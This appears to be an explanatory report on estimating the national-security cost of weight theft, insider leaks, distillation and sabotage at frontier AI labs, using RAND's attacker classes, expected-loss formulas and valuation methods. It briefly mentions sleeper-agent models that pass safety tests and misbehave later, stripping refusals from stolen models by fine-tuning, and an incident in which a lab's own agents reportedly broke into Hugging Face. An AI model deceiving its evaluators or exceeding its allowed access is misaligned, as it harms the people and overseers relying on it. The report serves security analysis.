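# Measuring the national-security cost of a breach or insider theft at an AI lab

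## What can be lost at an AI lab, and what does "national-security cost" mean?

A frontier AI developer, or AI lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American examples. Their models and methods have great commercial value, and the US government also treats them as a matter of national security. The national-security cost of a breach is, in the widest sense, what a country loses when an outsider steals from such a lab or an insider betrays or sabotages it. Analysts, officials and courts have tried to express that loss as a probability, a dollar amount, months of lost lead, expected harm or a grade on a severity scale. No government has adopted any of these as its official measure.

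### What an attacker can take or damage

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that governments approve frontier models before developers train or deploy them, describes the weights as amounting to one computer file in the lab, and access to that file as equivalent to having trained the model oneself, but without spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

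The file is valuable because nearly all the expensive work is done before it exists. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, the US policy research organisation, lists the ingredients as computing power, training data and the developer's algorithmic improvements. The computing power cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, though these figures are now old. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the time. At that price, the $78 million would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief would still need some details of the architecture and a few competent engineers, which Nevo considered minor requirements.

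That is probably slightly overstated. A RAND passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) says only that a model can in some cases be used at "a tiny fraction" of the training cost. One query is cheap, but serving millions of users takes data centres. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that its author calls hastily written, argues that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI with a stolen model because such a state lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

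A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. The theft leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it. Even if the theft is discovered, no one can verify that a foreign intelligence service has deleted every copy. Most of the developer's controls also stop working, because they run on its own servers. The developer can monitor what customers ask and close their accounts, but it can do neither to a thief who runs the model on separate hardware. Refusals trained into the model survive the copying, but as Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Banerjee mentions one way to identify a stolen model, a secret passphrase that triggers a telltale response. This works only if the thief lets outsiders use the model, which a state that wants it for its own hackers has no reason to do.

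Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and findings that let a developer train better models with the same computing power. They are spread across code, documents, chat channels and people's heads. According to Banerjee, the weights reveal little about how the developer built the model beyond its architecture, unless the developer trained it on internal documents that a thief could extract from it. Stealing only the weights therefore gives a thief one model, which will become outdated, whereas the secrets would let a thief with enough chips build later models.

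Secrets are also harder to restrict, because researchers need them for their work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read details of projects unrelated to their job. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that the main one does not contain the weights.

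Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, here mostly without the owner's permission. It can be done through accounts, without a break-in. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say this saved the firms time and money. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the campaigns "threaten to close the gap" with American companies, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

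The advisory's dates for DeepSeek's distillation are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of the Chinese models. Anyone estimating how many months distillation saved would need consistent dates.

Sabotage damages the lab's own work, for example by corrupting training data, altering code or planting a hidden behaviour in a model. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites "sleeper agent" models, which researchers built to pass safety evaluations and misbehave later. It warns that China could use such techniques against systems meant for American infrastructure or defence. The attacker may not get a copy of anything, but the victim loses time or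 ends up relying on a system with a deliberate fault.

An insider is someone with authorised access, and an insider threat is the risk that such a person harms the organisation, on purpose or by mistake. Insiders can do any of the things described above. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that if 50 employees can read the weights and each is 98% certain not to leak them, the chance that none does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. This assumes the employees act independently, and the 98% is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly the risk of a leak grows as more people get access.

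### Whose loss?

Every loss figure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the theft (the counterfactual). The figure depends on whose position one compares.

- **Private loss** falls on the developer: lost sales, a lower company value, the cost of investigating and of rebuilding its defences.
- **National economic loss** is the fall in the whole country's income. It includes the developer's loss, less whatever other residents gain.
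- **Strategic loss** is a rival state's gain in military, intelligence or technological position.

Officials tend to treat economic, national-security and competitive losses as one. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of bugging a meeting room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) included a statement by the FBI's director, Kash Patel, that mentioned economic strength, national security and the country's "competitive edge" together. This explains why the FBI cares, but it can't be the basis for a cost estimate because the three losses can differ in size and even in sign.

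Distillation can add to an American AI company's revenue in the same quarter that it narrows the national lead. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The American company was therefore paid for outputs that helped its rivals catch up. It may still have lost money on the subscriptions, since heavy users can cost more to serve than a flat fee brings in, and it may lose customers later.

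Theft by a state can produce the same split between the developer's loss and the country's. A foreign service that steals an unreleased model and uses it only inside its own laboratories takes no customers from the developer. Banerjee sees most of the value of theft in such internal use. If the model sped up AI research fivefold, his hypothetical figure, a lagging country could use it to leap ahead. By contrast, when one American lab steals from another, the victim may lose a great deal of money, but much of it goes to another American company, and no foreign rival gains directly.

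The kind of harm also determines how long the loss matters. Rodriguez and Harris asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation of models arrives. Nevo agreed that this matters for competition between countries, though he thought a thief might still gain years. He thought it hardly mattered for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

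### Before the event and after it

A lab deciding how much to spend on security faces thefts that may never happen. The usual quantity for that decision is the expected loss, the probability of each scenario multiplied by the loss it would cause, summed over the scenarios:

Expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ = Σ pᵢLᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of scenario i within some period, normally a year, and Lᵢ is the loss if it happens. The scenarios must not overlap, or the sum counts some losses twice.

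In an invented example, a lab faces a 20% chance each year of losing research notes worth $50 million to it, a 2% chance of a theft of weights that would cost it $2 billion, and a 0.5% chance of sabotage that would cost it $4 billion. Its expected loss is $10 million + $40 million + $20 million, or $70 million a year. The lab is offered a system that would halve the chance of the weights theft for $100 million a year. The system would save the lab 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million a year, so the lab should decline. But if the same theft would cost the country $20 billion in total, the system would save the country $200 million a year, twice its price.

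This gap can open even when nobody at the lab is careless. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, recommends public investment in security measures "that individual companies cannot justify commercially". The paper discloses that several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

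Once a theft has happened, its earlier probability no longer matters. A government that learns of the theft needs to know its severity, meaning how bad this event is, to decide whether to warn allies, retaliate or help the lab rebuild. In the invented example, the relevant figure is now $2 billion or $20 billion rather than $70 million. Severity is still uncertain because much depends on what the thief does with the copy.

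Expected loss and actual loss can rank the same events differently. A 2% chance of losing $2 billion and an 80% chance of losing $50 million both have an expected loss of $40 million, so by that measure they justify the same budget. But if the losses occur, the $2 billion loss is a national emergency, while the $50 million loss is a short-term setback for the company.

### The public record

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. News searches in December 2026 found none since. This does not rule out thefts that were undetected or never made public. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to a Russian espionage group, the intruders had undetected access to government and company networks for about 14 months, according to an estimate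 Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris. He added that private victims often play down what they lost and that governments often classify it.

The confirmed cases involve secrets and internal systems. The Indian Express reports that an outsider broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only chat channels open to the whole company. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages on Google's AI technology.

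In 2026, security firms broke into two AI labs and reported what they found. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that three researchers at Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code in July, in under 72 hours and with less than $3,000 of AI usage. In October, the start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic through flaws in third-party business software. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data and Slack messages, among other things, but not source code or weights.

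These accounts do not support Infobae's conclusion that the labs' protections for their models withstood the attacks, because nothing in them shows that the intruders tried to take the weights. The assurance that nobody reached the weights comes from Anthropic itself. In December, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times story that puts both labs at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, though Reuters could not verify the story.

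The bugging case remains an allegation. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on the computer of the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI in September 2026. Many involve discussions of "what may be trade secrets", according to a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Alfozan, who is charged with eavesdropping, has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. A judge has since ordered his release on a $1 million bond (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026), and his trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

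### The worked case

No theft of model weights has been confirmed, so this report applies the measures to a hypothetical one. In this case, a state intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model with help from an insider. The numbers are assumptions, not estimates for a real lab.

| Stipulation | Value | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final training run | $1 billion | Replacement cost |
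| Lead over the best model made in the thief's country | 6 months | Lead time |
| Delay before the developer discovers the theft | 3 months | Harm done before anyone responds |
| Probability of the theft, judged beforehand | 5% a year | Expected loss |

A 5% annual probability, if it stays constant, gives about a 23% chance of at least one such theft in five years. The three months of undetected use are short compared with the 14 months in the SolarWinds operation, but they cover half of the six-month lead. By the time the developer discovers the theft, the thief's country might have been only three months from building an equal model on its own.

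The case does not specify how many chips the thief can spare to run the model. It also covers only the theft of the weights, so it may understate the loss. Banerjee thinks an attacker able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too.

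## How likely is a theft, and can the probability be estimated?

The 5% annual probability in the worked case is an assumption. To replace it with an estimate, an analyst would need to know how often attackers try to steal a lab's weights and how often they succeed. Researchers have published a fair amount on what different attackers can do, but almost nothing on how often they try.

### Attacker classes and security levels

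The usual starting point is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which divides attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. A class describes a single operation, so a cheap operation and a very expensive one run by the same intelligence service against different targets can belong to different classes.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Level meant to stop it |
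|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state services, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
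| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

OC3 includes both syndicates and insiders. Insiders have far less money and skill, but they are in this class because they start with access and because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a syndicate. OC4 and OC5 attackers can also draw on state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications. The top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

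An intelligence service working with an insider, as in the worked case, belongs in OC4 or OC5. The full OC4 budget is 1% of the $1 billion that the stolen model cost to train, so the cost would hardly deter the thief. The operation would probably cost even less than that budget. Nevo and colleagues point out that states reuse the tools and infrastructure they build, which makes each further attack cheap.

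The security levels correspond to the attacker classes. RAND (2024) defines level 3 as a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and level 4 as one that can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state institutions. It does not give a probability for "likely". Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

### How experts rated the attacks

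To decide which protections belong at which level, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, including compromised credentials, supply chains, physical access and human intelligence (attacks that work through people). They interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, six national-security officials, six industry security specialists, four independent AI experts and two insider-threat specialists.

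The experts first estimated how feasible each attack was for each class, then commented on draft scores, and finally discussed them in workshops. Most gave feedback on only a minority of the attacks. Some offered ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers, so the final scores are the researchers' rough summary of opinion and not calculated averages. The scores run from 1 to 5, and each stands for a band of probability:

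- 1: up to 20%
- 2: 20–40%
- 3: 40–60%
- 4: 60–80%
- 5: more than 80%

Amateurs get the lowest score on 28 of the 38 attacks. The top state class gets the highest score on 20, including all five human-intelligence attacks, where amateurs score 1 on each.

A score of 1 can still mean a serious risk. Nevo and colleagues treat an attack as feasible for a class only if it scores above 1, and they use this cut-off when they assign protections to levels. An attack with a 15% chance of success would therefore count as infeasible, even though 15% is three times the annual probability in the worked case. Nevo and colleagues also considered other factors, such as the need for several layers of defence, so a lab at the right level may well stop such an attack.

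The experts agreed more about the three lower classes than about the two state classes, and more about purely digital attacks than about physical access, supply chains or human intelligence. The worked case combines a state attacker with a human source, so the scores that apply to it are the least certain. The experts did generally agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to research secrets. The researchers kept the five attacker classes, listed 44 kinds of attack and consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025. The experts rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class, even amateurs, since an employee may give away a method in conversation. But they answered only yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted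 the combined answers to a five-point scale. A score of 4 therefore reflects how many experts thought an attack feasible, not a 60–80% chance that it would succeed.

The 2024 scores may also be out of date. Nevo and colleagues warned that the feasibility of some attacks, including all those specific to AI, could change very quickly. Hacktron's intrusion into OpenAI's internal code in July 2026 was within the means of an OC2 attacker, a lone professional, if the researchers' pay is excluded. This suggests that AI tools have made the lower classes of attacker more capable than their budgets imply, although the intrusion did not test how well OpenAI guards its weights.

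### Why a rating is not an annual probability

The score for a state attacker is the chance that one operation succeeds if it is attempted. The experts considered whether an attacker would be willing to carry out the attack, but not how many operations anyone would launch against a lab in a year. This is the first reason not to use the score as the chance of a theft.

The scores also overstate the chance of a complete theft from a frontier lab. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. And the experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with level 1 protection, while a frontier lab should be harder to steal from.

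An analyst also can't simply multiply the scores together. Suppose a theft takes three steps and the attacker has an 80% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. If they all depend on the same thing, such as whether the lab's security team is paying attention, it could be as high as 80%. When the attacker has alternative routes, wrongly assuming independence can instead overstate the chance of success. Three routes with a 50% chance each give the attacker an 88% chance that at least one works if they are independent, but only 50% if they all depend on the same weakness. Nevo and colleagues rated each attack in isolation and acknowledge that this does not capture an attacker's ability to combine them.

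Even a reliable figure for a complete theft would need the number of attempts. If q is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts in a year, and if the attempts are independent, then:

Annual probability = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (q), the annual probability of theft is 10% with one attempt a year, 41% with five and 88% with 20. Very different combinations of q and the number of attempts a year (n) can also produce the same annual probability. Five attempts a year with a 1% chance each give 4.9%, almost exactly the worked case's figure, and one attempt every two years with a 10% chance gives about the same. Nobody outside the attacking services knows n. The figure of 100 OC4 operations a year can't be used in its place because it describes what a leading state can do against all its targets combined.

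### How well protected are the labs?

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic had protection at or just below level 3. The report is unverified, but if it is correct, a low estimate of the probability of theft is harder to defend than it would be if the labs were known to have level 5 protection. According to Daily Sabah, neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment.

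Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen now directs research at a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

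The companies did not dispute the rating in the replies that Protothema reports. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national-security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

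Gupta reports that Anthropic had already acknowledged, in an August risk report, that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. The company added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. This is better evidence than the accounts of the two unnamed people, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

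A lab fully at level 3 should be able to stop most criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. That standard does not extend to state operations in OC4 or OC5, including the worked case, in which an intelligence service backs the insider. A lab just below level 3 cannot be confident of stopping even ordinary insiders. RAND calls insider threats one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2.

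RAND says its security levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that judging whether a real system meets one is difficult and even controversial. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same lab. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought it was not yet feasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, so more spending would not quickly bring a lab to the top level.

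The December account is therefore a reason to take the risk of theft by a state seriously, but it doesn't justify choosing 5% over 2% or 15%, because nobody has measured how often labs at each level have their weights stolen.

### What forecasters have published

No expert panel seems to have published an annual probability for the theft of a frontier model's weights. Forecasting platforms have come closest, but their questions cover narrower or different events.

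The most recent example, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*..., concerns a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 9 September 2026, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had also taken OpenAI weights. This is the probability of a confirmation about one past incident, so it does not give a rate for future thefts.

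The wording of Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier*... is much closer to what an analyst needs. It covers weights "stolen or leaked" from any frontier lab before 1 January 2030. But only six forecasters had answered it, too few to treat as the judgement of a crowd, and a careless leak would count the same as a foreign intelligence operation.

In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance that the weights of OPT-175B, a Meta model, would become public through a leak or hack by 2023. That did not happen, but by early March 2023 the weights of a newer Meta model had leaked. This is a reason to doubt that the 1% estimate applied to leading models in general.

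Some published numbers carry almost no information. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the question *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*... has a 2030 deadline and stood at 50% after very little trading. A theft that remained secret would not count, because the question requires public attribution to a Russian actor.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, extends RAND's levels so that a lab can have one level for its weights and another for its algorithmic secrets. It also forecasts how the levels of the leading American and Chinese projects will change. These forecasts are useful for estimating q, because a theft attempted in 2028 would face the defences in place that year. In the scenario, China steals the leading American lab's weights in 2027, but readers can't infer from an event in a story whether its probability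 was 10% or 90%.

### The effect of choosing 1%, 5% or 20%

Without a reliable estimate of the annual probability of theft, p, it makes sense to test how much the assumed value affects the result. If p is constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

| Annual probability | Chance of at least one theft in five years | Expected loss per year for each $1 billion lost in a theft |
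|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | $10 million |
| 5% | 22.6% | $50 million |
| 20% | 67.2% | $200 million |

A lab would probably get through the five years without a theft if the annual probability were 1%, but probably not if it were 20%. If a theft would cause a $1 billion loss, a protective system that removed the whole risk for $100 million a year would be worth buying at 20% but not at 5%. The published evidence doesn't clearly rule out any of these three rates.

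An analyst who cannot choose between the three annual rates can use their average, about 8.7%, to calculate the expected loss in the coming year. For the chance of at least one theft over five years, averaging the three five-year results gives about 32%, which is the right figure if the true rate is one of the three and the analyst thinks them equally likely. Applying the average rate to all five years gives 36% instead, because it treats each year's rate as a new, independent draw, when in fact a lab that has a low rate this year will also have it next year.

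The annual rate is also unlikely to stay constant. If it began at 5% and rose by two percentage points a year, to 13% in the fifth year, the five-year probability would be about 38% instead of 23%. Stronger models are more attractive targets, but labs may also improve their defences, so the rate could rise or fall.

### Thefts that nobody sees

Insurers and safety regulators often estimate a probability by counting past events, but no theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed. Nevo and colleagues mention one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cite Meta and the French developer Mistral. Including leaks would therefore raise the count from zero to one or two.

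The known cases are leaks because the loss becomes visible when someone puts a model online, but not when a state keeps a copy private.

A count of zero thefts is only weak evidence that theft is rare, even if every theft comes to light. Suppose five labs have each operated for four years without a theft, for a total of 20 lab-years. By the usual 95% standard, this record is compatible with any annual rate up to about 14% per lab, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no thefts. If only a quarter of thefts become public, the limit rises to about 56%. The numbers of labs and years are illustrative, but any plausible choice would give a similar result.

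A quarter may be optimistic, because many of the national-security experts who spoke to Nevo and colleagues said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The attacks that do become known are also a biased sample, since clumsy intruders are caught more often than skilled ones. A base rate built from detected cases therefore understates state operations most.

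Delays in discovery lower the count further. Most advanced operations last for years before anyone discovers them, according to Nevo and colleagues, so the most recent years in any record are the least complete. Even with the worked case's three-month delay, someone counting thefts on 31 December would miss those from October onwards. If labs get better at detection, confirmed thefts may rise in a year when actual thefts fall.

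## What are stolen weights or research secrets worth in money?

To calculate an expected loss, an analyst needs the size of the loss as well as its probability. Accountants face a similar problem with intangible assets such as patents, software and brands, which they value in three standard ways. Under the cost method, they add up what it cost to build the asset, or what it would cost to rebuild it. Under the income method, they estimate the profits the asset will bring in and convert them to a present value. Under the market method, they look for the prices buyers paid for similar assets.

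Theft of weights complicates all three valuation methods because the owner keeps the original and has nothing to rebuild. The cost method therefore measures what the thief saves, and the income method gives different values for the owner and the thief.

### What it cost to build

The final training run is the easiest part to price. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing power for a current frontier run costs about $500 million, and they report projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. The worked case's $1 billion is at the bottom of that range.

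Before the final training run, researchers do many smaller ones to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that experiments take up most of the computing budget at AI labs. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing power in 2025.

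Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the company's prospectus. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic doesn't disclose the split between these uses, so outsiders can't work out what any one model cost.

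Cost estimates for the Chinese developer DeepSeek vary widely depending on what they include. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, about 90 times as much. Both figures could be right, because the larger one covers machines that DeepSeek also used for other work and could keep using after that run.

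Labour costs depend on who does the rebuilding. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek. At those rates, a year's work by 300 junior researchers would cost $105 million at the two American labs and $30 million to $60 million at DeepSeek. A thief in China would therefore save less on salaries than the American owner had paid.

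| Part of the cost | Published figure | Is a thief of the weights spared it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | About $500 million now, $1–10 billion next | Yes |
| Failed runs and experiments | Most of a lab's computing budget | For this model, but not for the next one |
| Data | Varies with the mix of web text, paid labelling and machine-made examples | Yes, but the thief doesn't get the dataset |
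| Research staff | About $350,000 a year for a junior scientist | Mostly, apart from a few engineers to run the model |
| Running the model | $2.38 billion for Anthropic's customers in six months | No |

Suppose, as an invented figure, that the final run in the worked case used a fifth of the computing power that went into developing the model. Counting all of that computing power would raise the model's computing cost from $1 billion to $5 billion. Development cost appeals to both courts and analysts because the owner has invoices for it. But the thief might have reached the same point for less than the owner spent.

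Imitators can often skip many of the original experiments. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several labs also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less computing power. The $5 billion is therefore probably too high an estimate of the thief's savings.

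The $1 billion figure can also understate what the theft is worth to a state that can't obtain enough advanced chips. That state couldn't have trained the model for $1 billion, or perhaps at any price it could pay that year.

### How quickly the cost falls

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. If the power needed falls by a factor of g each year and its price stays the same, then a model that cost C can be rebuilt t months later for:

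Cost after t months = C ÷ g^(t/12)

Published estimates of g vary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold fall each year. Bengio and colleagues give a range of twofold to sixfold. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) uses a fourfold fall, but that figure includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

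The table applies each rate to the worked case's $1 billion training run.

| Yearly fall | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $841 million | $707 million | $500 million |
| Threefold | $760 million | $577 million | $333 million |
| Fourfold | $707 million | $500 million | $250 million |
| Sixfold | $639 million | $408 million | $167 million |

In the worked case, the thief's country is six months behind. If it would have trained an equal model six months later, the theft saves it the $577 million that run would have cost at the threefold rate, not $1 billion. It saves this money only if it cancels its own run, and a country that wants to keep building models has good reason not to, since it would miss the practice. It might then save nothing and still gain six months' use of the model, which the cost method leaves out.

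These figures also apply only if whoever rebuilds the model knows the new methods. An improvement that a lab keeps secret lowers the lab's costs but not an outsider's. Epoch AI adds that some innovations, including the transformer design behind modern language models, save more at larger scales. A builder with a small budget would benefit less from them.

Free models can bring the replacement cost down much faster. Once a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can download a substitute for the stolen copy. Epoch AI describes the lag between these open-weight models and the frontier as "constant-ish". Banerjee supposes a lag of a couple of months and argues that frontier weights would then add little to what a thief could get for free. On that assumption, the thief in the worked case would gain perhaps two months' advantage.

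That lag may be too short for the capability the thief wants. Many open models come from Chinese labs, some of which train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI warns that models trained this way may do well on particular benchmarks but less well in general. An open model could therefore match the stolen one's test scores and still be worse at, say, breaking into networks. The lag could also grow if the leading open developers stop publishing their weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases.

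### When running the model is the main expense

A thief still has to pay for inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. Ord argues that stolen weights lose much of their value if inference becomes the main expense. In his scenario, training runs stay about the size of GPT-4's while developers improve results by using 100 times more inference. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of a GPT-4-sized training run, which falls about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay the hundredfold running costs, which would far exceed the cost of training if the stolen model were used as widely as leading models are today.

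A current frontier training run costs about six times the $78 million for GPT-4, so stealing a leading model now saves a thief more. Ord put forward the plateau as a scenario, not a forecast. He also considered the possibility that developers would use the extra inference during training, for example by letting a model think for a long time about hard problems and then training a new model on the answers. Much of the benefit of that inference would then end up in the weights, and the thief would get it too.

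Ord is right about running costs for a thief who wants to use the model on a large scale. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026. Every six months, a thief who ran the worked case's model on that scale, at similar cost, would spend more than twice the price of its training run.

Many uses need far less inference. If running the stolen model cost 50 cents per 1,000 tokens, about 100 times the old price given earlier, a hacking team that used 100 million tokens to search a target's software for weaknesses would pay $50,000. Someone who wanted help with a weapon might need only a few long conversations. For these uses, the cost of inference would hardly affect the value of the theft.

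The thief could also use the stolen model to train a cheaper one. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of output were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. At 50 cents per 1,000 tokens, that much output would cost $2 million, or 0.2% of the cost of the worked case's training run. Training the smaller model would add to this. The smaller model would also lose some ability. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

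Monitoring a whole population's messages would take a lot of computing power. So would running thousands of copies of a model to speed up AI research, and the copies would also need chips for their experiments. Ord's argument is strongest for these uses, because a country short of chips could get only part of the benefit.

But Ord points out that a user can use 1,000 times the normal amount of computing on a hard mathematical problem and the normal amount on everything else. An intelligence service with a few thousand chips could likewise save them for its most important targets.

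### Profit lost and profit gained

Under the income method, an analyst compares the owner's profits with and without the theft:

Loss = Σ (profit without the theft − profit with it) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here t is the number of years until the profit would arrive, r is the yearly discount rate, and the sum runs over the years affected. In the worked case, discounting at 10% a year reduces the value by less than 5% over six months, far less than the fall in replacement cost.

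The developer loses no sales if the thief only uses the model internally. If the thief publishes the weights, customers may leave, and the analyst then has to decide how much profit to count for each lost sale. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, or 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which also accounts for research and other costs.

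If a developer with these margins lost $1 billion in sales, it would lose $660 million to $850 million in profit by the first two figures but only $110 million by the third. The higher figures are the better guide in the short run, because losing a customer does not reduce research spending. However, Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing capacity than it has. If other customers bought the freed capacity, the developer might lose almost nothing.

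Reported profits can't replace this calculation, because an analyst who used them to value Anthropic's models would conclude that the models were worth nothing. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Most of the net loss was an accounting charge that arose mainly because the company had become more valuable.

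A thief's gain is even harder to express as income. An intelligence service sells nothing, so the analyst would have to put a price on better hacking or faster weapons research. A criminal group might earn income from fraud or extortion, but its victims' losses could be much larger than its profit.

### What a buyer would pay

The market method values an asset using known prices for similar assets, and there are few for secret model weights. Anthropic's customers pay for tokens or subscriptions, which let them use a model on servers the company controls for as long as they keep paying. Someone who buys a copy of the weights can use it indefinitely but has to supply the chips. Open weights are free, but that doesn't show what a better, secret model would sell for.

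Illicit sales would leave few records, and their prices would be hard to interpret. A buyer would pay less because the seller might have sold the same file to someone else.

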